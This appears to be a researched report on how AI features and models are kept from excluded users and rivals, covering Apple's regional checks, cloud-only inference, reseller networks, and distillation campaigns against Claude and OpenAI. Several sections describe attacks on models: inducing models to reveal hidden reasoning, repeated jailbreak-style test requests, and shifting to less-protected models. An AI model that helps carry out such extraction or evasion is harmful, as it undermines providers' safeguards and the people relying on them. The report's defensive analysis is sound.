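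## Do region, account and hardware checks keep AI features off excluded devices?

How well these checks work depends mostly on which facts they use. For about two years, Apple has kept its AI features off iPhones made for mainland China, and owners have not been able to get them by changing settings or leaving the country. In the European Union, Apple's exclusion has depended largely on the owner's account, and people have got around it easily, though with some inconvenience. Microsoft limited a Windows feature called Recall to a new kind of computer, but an enthusiast got it running on an older computer before the new kind went on sale.

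### What an eligibility check looks at

hsu.cy's *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024), an independent analysis that draws on a programmer's reconstruction of Apple's software, lists facts that an iPhone can use in an eligibility check. They include the market Apple made the phone for, the country it is in now, the country of the owner's billing account, the language settings, and whether the hardware can run generative AI.

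An iPhone works out its country from satellite positioning, the mobile network's country code, nearby Wi-Fi access points and the estimates of other devices in the area, so a false reading from one source may not change the result.

Some of these facts are much easier for an owner to change than others:

| Fact | What it takes to change it | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Choosing another language | Using the phone in that language |
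| Account region | Using an account from another country | Losing access to some purchases and subscriptions |
| Current country | Travelling | The trip |
| Market the device was made for | Buying another device | The price of the device |
| Processor | Buying another device | The price of the device |

The last two rows assume that the owner cannot make the device report something false about itself.

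A rule usually combines several conditions. In September 2024, according to hsu.cy, an iPhone could use Apple Intelligence, Apple's group of AI features, only if it was not a China model, Siri was set to US English, and the display language was a form of English other than Indian or Singaporean. Rules can also allow for travel. For example, one payment feature tied to the EU stayed on for 30 days after the owner stopped qualifying, and then the phone switched it off.

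### Deciding on the device or on a server

The iPhone's operating system does much of this checking itself. Apple keeps some of the rules in the system's code and others in separate files. According to hsu.cy, this is probably meant to make the rules easier to update remotely.

A check on the device works without an internet connection, but someone who gains enough control of the operating system can change the facts it relies on, the rule it applies or the result it stores. If a server decides instead, the owner cannot edit the rule, and the company can start refusing requests it used to accept.

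Even when a server decides which devices get a feature, it needs accurate information, which often comes from the device. In 2024, some owners of older iPhones changed the information Apple's server used, so it treated their phones as newer models and gave them a new version of Siri. They did not get the features that depended on a model running on the phone.

Attestation can close this gap for the phone's model and software, but it cannot show that the phone is in Germany, because location comes from radio signals outside the chip.

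A provider can also use attestation to refuse phones with altered system software, as Google recommends for apps that use its cloud models. For a model stored on the phone, this check is weaker if the phone itself acts on the result, because altered software could ignore a refusal. The check is more useful if a server withholds something the phone needs, such as the model download, but the provider loses much of that leverage once the phone has the model.

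Microsoft authorises apps that use its built-in language model, but this does not replace such a test. When Microsoft approves an app, it learns nothing about the computers the app will run on or whether their owners have modified Windows.

### Why moving abroad did not help owners of Chinese iPhones

Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed Chinese partners and official approval before it could offer the features there. In the meantime, Apple published a rule for mainland China that amounts to this:

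blocked = bought in mainland China, OR (now in mainland China AND account registered there)

Under this rule, an American visitor to Shanghai could keep using the features. A Shanghai resident with a phone bought abroad could use them only while outside mainland China or with a foreign account. On a phone bought in Shanghai, the features were blocked everywhere, whatever account the owner used.

Owners' experiences fit the rule. 9to5Mac's *PSA*, written after Apple added more languages in iOS 18.4, describes a reader who bought an iPhone on a visit to China and still could not find Apple Intelligence after leaving. In *Apple Intelligence on Devices Purchased in China, Used Abroad* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, the owner of a MacBook Air bought in China still lacked the features after moving to Singapore and changing the region of both the computer and the account.

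The check probably looks at the device's model, although Apple's wording refers to where the customer bought it. Apple gives devices for mainland China a model number ending in CH/A. In another support thread, *Apple Intelligence availability on iPhone 16 Pro Max (Model CH)* (2025), someone who had bought and activated such a phone in the United Arab Emirates asked whether it would ever get Apple Intelligence. That phone should have qualified if eligibility depended on the place of purchase. This is only one owner's account, but it agrees with hsu.cy's finding that the software looks up the region recorded for the model.

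heise online's *Apple devices from China* calls this a hard geoblock, and a reply to the MacBook owner calls it a hardware restriction. Both descriptions are slightly misleading. The Chinese iPhones had processors that could run the features, and software refused to turn them on. The check was hard to evade because it used a fact that the owner could not change in the settings.

People got past the eligibility check during testing. hsu.cy reports that in 2024 there were known ways to enable Apple Intelligence on Chinese and European devices running test versions of iOS, using a security flaw that had existed for several years. Apple fixed the flaw in the fifth test version of iOS 18.1, shortly before the features reached the public. The methods were blocked because Apple repaired the operating system, not because the eligibility check was especially strong. The analysis dates from September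 2024, so it cannot show whether anyone found another way in over the next two years.

We can't settle that from the forum posts either, because people ask Apple for help when nothing has worked, and anyone who had switched the features on would have no reason to write.

### The day Apple switched it on by mistake

Apple Intelligence appeared on iPhones in mainland China early on 31 March 2026, local time. Owners posted screenshots of the new menu, and some downloaded the model and tried it. AppleInsider (2026) reported that the release lacked regulatory approval and that the feature was already unavailable.

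*Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (City News Service, 2026) reports Apple's explanation that a software glitch had released the AI features on iPhones in mainland China, and that it had quickly fixed the problem. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman also thought the release was accidental, partly because the system seemed to use Google's image search, which China blocks. 9to5Mac said the release appeared widespread, but nobody gave a number.

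The incident is the best evidence that the excluded phones lacked only permission to run the features, which worked on Chinese iPhones as soon as the check allowed them. Apple also seems to have been able to withdraw that permission remotely, since the menu soon disappeared and no report mentions owners installing a new version of iOS.

Owners who had already downloaded the model lost access too, so an eligibility check can stop the operating system from running a model already on the phone, as well as block new downloads. City News Service does not report whether Apple also deleted the files. If Apple didn't, those phones still held the weights of a model their owners had no official way to use.

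### Approval, and a separate version for China

The legal route took much longer. China's Cyberspace Administration registered Apple's on-device AI service in July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*, but Apple needed further clearance before it could offer the service to consumers. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that by mid-October the industry ministry had issued permits for adding two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones.

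Apple released a test version of Apple Intelligence for China to developers on 4 November. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) lists writing tools, live translation, photo editing and summaries of emails and notifications among its features. Owners must download up to 7 GB of data before any of them work, according to 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026), a Chinese news report.

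The public version had not shipped by 2 December, when MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still described it as due that month with iOS 27.3. Apart from the accident in March, the exclusion had by then lasted just over 25 months, longer than many AI models stay current. The Chinese release consists mainly of features that Apple announced in 2024. Chinese owners will still lack Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple introduced in June 2026.

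The model number check will also determine which version of Apple Intelligence a phone runs. In August, TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) described code for a separate Chinese version, whose security mechanism comes from a local company and is downloaded and updated automatically. MacDailyNews says that this mechanism filters content, and that phones sold in mainland China will stay on the Chinese version even when their owners travel.

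In 2025, 9to5Mac expected owners of Chinese devices to be able to use Apple Intelligence worldwide after it launched in China, while heise online expected the Western version to stay blocked. Both may turn out to be right. According to MacDailyNews, the only source so far, Apple Intelligence would work abroad on these phones, but only in the Chinese version. Ordinary owners have not yet been able to test this.

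Until now, a Chinese owner who got past the check would have gained a feature they did not have. After the launch, they would get the same kind of feature without the filter. Fewer people may want that, because most will be content with what they have, but the authorities would probably care more about those who get past the check.

### Weaker exclusions in Europe and elsewhere

Outside China and the EU, the early restrictions on Apple Intelligence excluded almost no one. The first test versions required owners to set their device's region to the United States. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Not Device Region Locked to US in Latest Betas* (2024) reports that Apple dropped this condition in August 2024 and then required only suitable language settings. The language requirement reflected which language the features supported more than it served as a barrier.

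The EU exclusion was stricter. When Apple Intelligence launched in October 2024, iPhone and iPad owners in the EU saw a message that it was not available in their region, while Mac owners could use it, according to Android Authority (2024). According to heise online, the block was difficult to get past at first, but anyone with an American App Store account could soon test the software relatively easily. Apple lifted the restriction in spring 2025.

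A similar exclusion began in 2026, when Apple delayed Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to open some of their functions to competitors. It said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. The European Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's, and Apple's only", according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). Siri AI was still missing from iPhones in the EU in October.

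The exclusion again covers iPhones and iPads but not Macs, so a person in Paris may be able to use Siri AI on a laptop but not on a phone. The exclusion is therefore clearly not meant to keep the technology secret from Europeans.

BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* describes the restriction as a rule against Apple accounts in the EU, which makes it much easier to avoid than the Chinese restriction. In *Siri AI in der EU*, the German blogger Alex Olma (2026) found that Siri AI appeared on an iPhone in the EU once the phone was signed in to the App Store with an American account. Apps from the German store still received updates, but various subscriptions and one-off purchases were missing. Olma considered the arrangement unusable long term and called it a glorified test.

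The account check deters people because they would lose other things they keep in the account by switching, so it deters someone with ten years of purchases far more than a student with a new phone and no subscriptions. Apple also has no flaw to repair, because the phone is applying the rule correctly to a real American account. Apple could give more weight to the phone's location, but it would then risk cutting off American visitors or having to give them a grace period, which others could use too.

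Account checks can also block people who qualify. Apple had promised Siri AI to EU owners of its Vision Pro headset. *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a user's post on Apple's developer forum, reported that many French owners with French accounts could not get it even after setting the headset to English. The software was an early test version, so this was more likely an error than a policy.

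### Nobody has counted the people who got through

No one has published an estimate of how many owners evaded the Chinese or European exclusion. The evidence consists of news reports, a blogger's experiment and forum complaints. It shows that the European check was easy to pass and that the usual ways of passing it failed on Chinese devices.

Apple could probably make a rough estimate from its own records by counting phones whose account region does not match their location. The count would be hard to interpret, because an American on holiday in Berlin would look the same as a Berliner with an American account. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of the iPhones in a country used foreign accounts, and that visitors and recent immigrants owned five-sixths of those. Only 0.5% of the phones would then belong to people evading the rule, so the count would exaggerate evasion sixfold.

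The Chinese exclusion is more likely than the EU one to have kept nearly everyone out. Owners could get around it only by exploiting a flaw in the operating system, which Apple could fix, and most people do not modify their phones. In the EU, the share of owners who got around the exclusion could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. Olma's experience suggests that some of those who get in do not stay, though that is evidence from only one blogger.

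### Recall on computers that were not supposed to run it

Recall takes frequent snapshots of a Windows user's screen so that the user can later search for anything they have seen by describing it in ordinary language. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it limited the feature to Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with a powerful neural processing unit (NPU).

On 23 May, a Windows enthusiast known as Albacore posted a video of Recall running on an older computer with an Arm processor and no such NPU. The first Copilot+ PCs were not due on sale until the following month, but the software was already in a preview version of Windows.

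Windows Central's *Windows 11 AI-powered Recall feature can run on unsupported PCs* says that Recall worked surprisingly well on unsupported hardware, while TechRadar's *Windows 11's Recall feature is already running on unsupported CPUs* found it a bit laggy. Both based their assessments on the same short video, without measurements. TechRadar also noted that Recall might struggle when searching a large collection of snapshots, which a brief demonstration would not show.

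Albacore thought that Recall should also work on computers with Intel and AMD processors, but could not test this because Microsoft had given computer makers only the Arm versions of the AI models. The missing files were thus a better barrier than the hardware check, which Albacore could get around. The lack of files was accidental and temporary, since Microsoft planned to support Copilot+ PCs with Intel and AMD chips later.

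### Performance rules and security barriers

Microsoft had reasons to want an NPU for Recall that were unrelated to keeping people out, so it would be a mistake to count Recall as a failed security measure. An NPU leaves the main and graphics processors free for other work, which is useful for a feature that runs in the background all day. If an enthusiast installs Recall on an old laptop and finds it slow, Microsoft has lost very little.

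The requirement also helped to sell computers. Windows Central noted that buying a Copilot+ PC was then the only official way to get Recall. A reader commented below the article that one high-end Nvidia graphics card could do far more AI calculations per second than the best NPU then available. A rule based on computing power alone would have admitted desktop computers with such cards. Microsoft may have excluded them because an NPU puts less load on the rest of the machine, or because it wanted to promote the new laptops. How much each reason counted is unclear from the published rule.

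Microsoft itself has since relaxed a similar restriction by extending Phi Silica beyond Copilot+ PCs. It is normal to relax a performance requirement once the software runs acceptably on more machines, but a company would be unlikely to relax a barrier it needed for security.

Apple similarly requires an A17 Pro chip or newer for Apple Intelligence on iPhones, which rules out every iPhone before the 15 Pro. Owners of older phones who obtained the new Siri in 2024 did not get the on-device features. A phone that is too slow or has too little memory will run a large model badly whatever its software reports, so a performance limit works partly without a check. A regional limit depends entirely on the check, because the excluded phones are as capable as the permitted ones.

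## What does keeping the model in the cloud prevent?

Cloud-only inference keeps the model's weights off phones and laptops, so device owners cannot copy them. It also lets the provider watch how each account uses the model and cut off any account. It has done much less to keep out people the provider refuses to serve. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, does not offer them in China. In 2026 it reported that Chinese competitors had still made well over a hundred million requests to Claude and had used many of the answers to train their own models.

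### From the device to the server and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the app encrypts it and sends it to the provider with a credential that identifies the account. The server checks that the account is valid and within its usage limit, and that the request seems to come from a permitted place. Many providers then run the question through a classifier, a smaller model that screens for prohibited uses. The main model produces an answer, a second classifier may check it, and the app receives a few kilobytes of text.

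Because the weights stay on the provider's servers, rooting the phone or reading its memory reveals only the question and the answer, which the user already had. Users also can't alter the weights, so they can't train away the model's refusals or run it without the provider's filters. Preventing extraction and preventing alteration are two of the four aims from the first section, and cloud-only inference serves both better than any barrier on the device.

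Confining the model to its intended app is harder, because any software with a valid credential can send it requests, and people steal credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took a company's AI credentials from one of its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks. But a company can cancel a stolen credential, which it can't do with a stolen model.

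### People the provider has excluded

The fourth aim, withholding the model from certain people, depends on the provider knowing who they are. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not offer its products in China, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there.

Chinese companies got around Anthropic's regional ban by using subsidiaries registered elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to acquire US technology. Anthropic responded in September 2025 by extending the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*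 (2025). A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company, for example, is now excluded.

A server cannot detect who owns a company from the company's requests, and detecting where a customer is located is not much easier. The server receives the network address of the last computer to forward the request, so a customer in Beijing who connects through an intermediary in Tokyo appears to be in Tokyo.

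An industry of resellers fills this intermediary role by opening large numbers of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then selling access to people the provider won't serve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, says that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

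Nobody has published an estimate of how many excluded people use these services, but individual cases suggest that such use is not rare. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that had bought access through resellers to run the invented characters in more than 20 dating apps. Those characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. These counts include only the users Anthropic caught, so they are a minimum.

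Providers have responded by asking more about their customers. Anthropic can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that don't comply. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban them together. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required anyone who resells direct access to its models to get approval first, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Companies that only build a model into a feature of their own app don't need approval.

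An identity check is most useful against a person who opens their own account. If a reseller passes the check, or pays somebody else to pass it, the provider learns nothing about the reseller's customers. An excluded user who buys access this way is still worse off than an ordinary customer, because the access may disappear without notice and the reseller can read every message sent and received. Anthropic says that resellers often save these conversations and that some sell them to AI companies.

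### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation trains an imitation on a model's answers, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights. A developer may also have the original model grade the imitation's attempts, and use the grades in training. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but there is a dispute over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

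OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Its September report gave newer and mostly larger figures. An exchange is one request and its answer:

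| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
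| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

At its peak, Alibaba's distillation campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A busy business customer might make as many, so volume alone doesn't identify a distiller. Anthropic looks for hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same request, all aimed at one narrow skill.

The counts are less precise than they look. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic had put Alibaba's campaign at nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The later figure is five times as high for a largely overlapping period. Traffic may have surged after the letter, or Anthropic may have traced more of the old traffic to Alibaba.

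Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

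OpenAI described a campaign that instead spread its requests across many accounts. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed activity on 1 July 2026 and saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four requests per user, few enough for each account to look ordinary. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

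### How good the evidence is

Most of these figures come from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic says it matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence and declined to share more.

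The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have mixed in data for later DeepSeek versions, but the dates as printed can't be right. DeepSeek may still have used distillation, but the error is a reason to be careful with the stronger claim about how much its models owe to it.

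The accused firms have said little in reply. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. That is a fair point about the technique and Anthropic's motives, but in making it he does not dispute that the exchanges took place. Anthropic later said that SenseTime had bought Claude conversations from data vendors too.

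### How much ability a copy gains

Modern models often write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is valuable for training because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it.

In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, the company tested how much the hidden part is worth. It had one of its strongest models do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of a weaker model, one on the summaries and the other on the full reasoning. Both then had a little reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct results. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two tests of hacking ability:

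| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for models allowed to reason at great length. When OpenAI allowed only about a thirtieth as much reasoning, the ExploitBench result after reinforcement learning reversed, with the copy trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the copy trained on full reasoning scoring 13.6%. So training on the full reasoning seems to help mainly when the copy is allowed to reason at length.

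Both copies learned from the same strong model, so the experiment measures only what the hidden reasoning adds, not the total ability that distillation transfers. The copy that saw only summaries, which any paying customer can collect, reached about 73% of the other's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that score came from the reinforcement learning and from what the weaker model could already do. OpenAI used one weaker model and one training method, and says it will try others.

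Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say by how much. It also found that a distilled model, which lacks the original's safeguards, can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

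It is uncertain how close a distilled model comes to its source. A distiller also needs computing power, a capable model to start from and skilled staff, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. But a rival keeps whatever it gains, because banning its accounts afterwards does not remove what the new model has learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make further lasting progress with each new generation of US models they distil. If the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, anyone can obtain them.

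### Making the answers harder to use

Providers can't withhold their models' answers from customers, so they have concentrated on hiding the reasoning and finding the accounts.

The July campaign against OpenAI targeted its models' reasoning. The company's software sent some of this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and the campaign's operators induced the models to reveal it in readable text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the encryption or get into a database. The company has since tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. It also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning, and runs classifiers on requests and answers.

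OpenAI tested the new defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers could see only what an outside customer sees, and they adapted their approach to the replies. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

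A 0.2% success rate is still useful to someone who can try often enough. Anthropic caught one company sending more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. At OpenAI's average rate, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. This is the "break once, break everywhere" problem from the first section, but a cloud provider is in a better position than a phone maker because it can see the attempts and any fix it makes reaches every user the same day.

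Strong defences on one model may also lead attackers to turn to another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

To find distillers' accounts, OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who grade its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial text, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. That figure shows how much enforcement OpenAI does, but not what share of distillers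 it finds.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the more aggressive step of subtly changing answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing why.

Some of these measures already affect honest customers. Many developers shorten or edit the earlier part of a long conversation to save money. With OpenAI's newer models, this discards the reasoning that followed, so the model has to redo it. 日本時事新聞 says this can raise costs, lengthen waits and make answers worse. The same report says that Anthropic's October defences cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. According to Anthropic, under 0.1% of legitimate requests are blocked by mistake. It charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November document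 gave no such error rate.

### Working out weights from the interface

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a provider's interface could also leak some of a model's weights. They recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees.

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by giving every candidate a score. The final layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Suppose that there are only two internal numbers, a and b, and four candidate words, with these scores:

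a,  b,  a + b,  2a − b

The first two of the four scores always determine the other two. Someone who saw enough complete sets of scores could work out that all four depended on only two internal numbers, and how. Ada had about 50,000 candidates and 1,024 internal numbers, so its final layer contained about 51 million weights. The researchers recovered these weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which may differ from the exact numbers OpenAI had stored.

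They also found the number of internal values in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then much more widely used, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI restricted how customers could combine a feature that exposed the scores with one that adjusted them, although some developers had legitimate uses for that combination.

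A final layer can't answer questions without the rest of the model, so recovering it doesn't provide a working copy. But its recovery did show that how well cloud-only inference hides the weights depends on what the interface reveals. A provider that returns only the text of an answer reveals far less than one that also returns detailed scores.

### Stealing the weights from the provider

The provider still holds the weights, and anyone who stole them would have the complete model. Two incidents in October 2026 drew attention to this danger, though there was no sign in either case that weights had been taken.

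TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that on 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. In the other case, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations.

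In the Cathedral case, getting into the office systems did not lead to the weights, which is mildly reassuring. The case is less reassuring about how long a determined attacker would need to get into those systems. The OpenAI case, if the accusation is true, involved an insider.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and set out five levels of security to match the five classes of attacker in the first section's table. It recommended keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software employees use to access them. Stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

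The model's size might slow down even a thief who broke into the server. A one-terabyte model takes nearly three hours to send out at 100 megabytes per second, which gives the company some chance of noticing. But the model on the server is usually worth much more than the one on the phone, and a single successful theft would be as irreversible as extracting a model from a device.

### Delay, expense and no connection

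The distance to the server adds a delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 56 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back. That hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write, but it matters for a keyboard that suggests a word after every tap. For harder tasks, the cloud may be quicker overall because a data centre has much faster processors than a phone.

When a model runs in the cloud, the provider pays for every request. As a hypothetical example, if 100 million users each made ten requests a day and each request cost a tenth of a cent, the provider would pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. With an on-device model, the customer has already bought the processor and pays for the electricity.

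A cloud-only feature also stops working whenever the connection fails or the provider's servers go down. And the same power to withdraw access that helps a company stop a reseller also lets it end a feature its customers have paid for.

These costs explain why phone makers use hybrid designs, in which a small model on the phone handles simple requests and a larger one on a server handles the rest. The weights that would be most expensive to lose stay on the server. But hybrid designs still send some personal data off the phone, and Apple and Google have built special servers to protect it.

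### Servers that the operator cannot read

An ordinary cloud provider can read its customers' requests, and customers can do little to check what happens to those requests. The users whose questions Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude believed they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says the forwarded material included live passwords and, in one case, surveillance footage that someone probably linked to the Chinese military was analysing.

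*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes Apple's system for running its larger models in the cloud. Attestation usually lets a company check a customer's device, but here the phone checks the company's server. The phone sends a request only if the server's attested software matches a version in Apple's public log of releases, and it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

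A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple. To show that it is entitled to use the service, the phone presents a single-use credential that doesn't identify its owner. The server deletes the request after answering, and Apple says that even its own administrators cannot read it. Outside researchers can inspect the server software and run it on a Mac with demonstration models, so Apple can allow this inspection without publishing the weights it uses in production.

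Google announced a similar system in *Private AI Compute* (2025). It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in a protected environment. The phone verifies that environment before sending it encrypted data. The first uses, on the Pixel 10 phone, included summaries of recordings and suggestions drawn from the user's messages.

Both designs keep the weights off the phone as completely as an ordinary cloud service does. However, the operator houses the servers and could attempt physical attacks like those on server TEEs to get the user's data, so the user still has to trust Apple or Google not to do so.

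Stronger privacy also weakens some of the provider's defences against misuse. Anthropic says that researchers linked to hostile states evaded its controls partly by abusing agreements not to keep records of customers' requests, and it argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data. Apple can still limit how many credentials it gives each device, but it can't read the requests to see whether hundreds of devices are sending versions of the same question, which is how Anthropic recognised the campaigns against Claude.

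## How long have similar restrictions lasted on consoles, phones, graphics cards and cars?

Restrictions on older kinds of consumer hardware have lasted anywhere from a few hours to more than twelve years. How long they lasted depended on how good the lock was, how badly people wanted to get past it, and whether the maker could repair a flaw after selling the device.

### Games consoles

Console makers usually earn more from games than from the machines, so they build consoles to run only software they have approved. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how, for decades, companies repeatedly introduced protections that outsiders then figured out and bypassed. Sony's first PlayStation, from 1994, checked for genuine discs, and people defeated the check with small add-on chips.

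The Xbox One's restrictions lasted unusually long. Microsoft launched the console in November 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). Almost six years later, Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that nobody had yet modified it to play pirated games.

Microsoft had prepared for attackers to break parts of the Xbox One's software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that Microsoft protected each layer separately and kept changing the keys, so a person who broke one version could not use that to decrypt or run the next. The only critical part these measures didn't cover was the boot ROM, which runs first when the console starts.

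In 2024 two researchers released a method that gave owners control of the part of the Xbox system where ordinary apps run. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the method did not allow piracy, and that owners could already control that part of the system by switching on Microsoft's official developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the method relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

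The boot ROM itself held until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack that gives control of all the software that loads after it. The console was then 12 years and 4 months old, and Microsoft had long since replaced it. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update, but according to Pure Xbox (2026), the attack works only on the 2013 model, requires several hardware changes and is very difficult to carry out. According to TechSpot, the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited, and the attack is useful to people who preserve old games. TechSpot also mentions speculation about an add-on chip that would make the attack easier to repeat.

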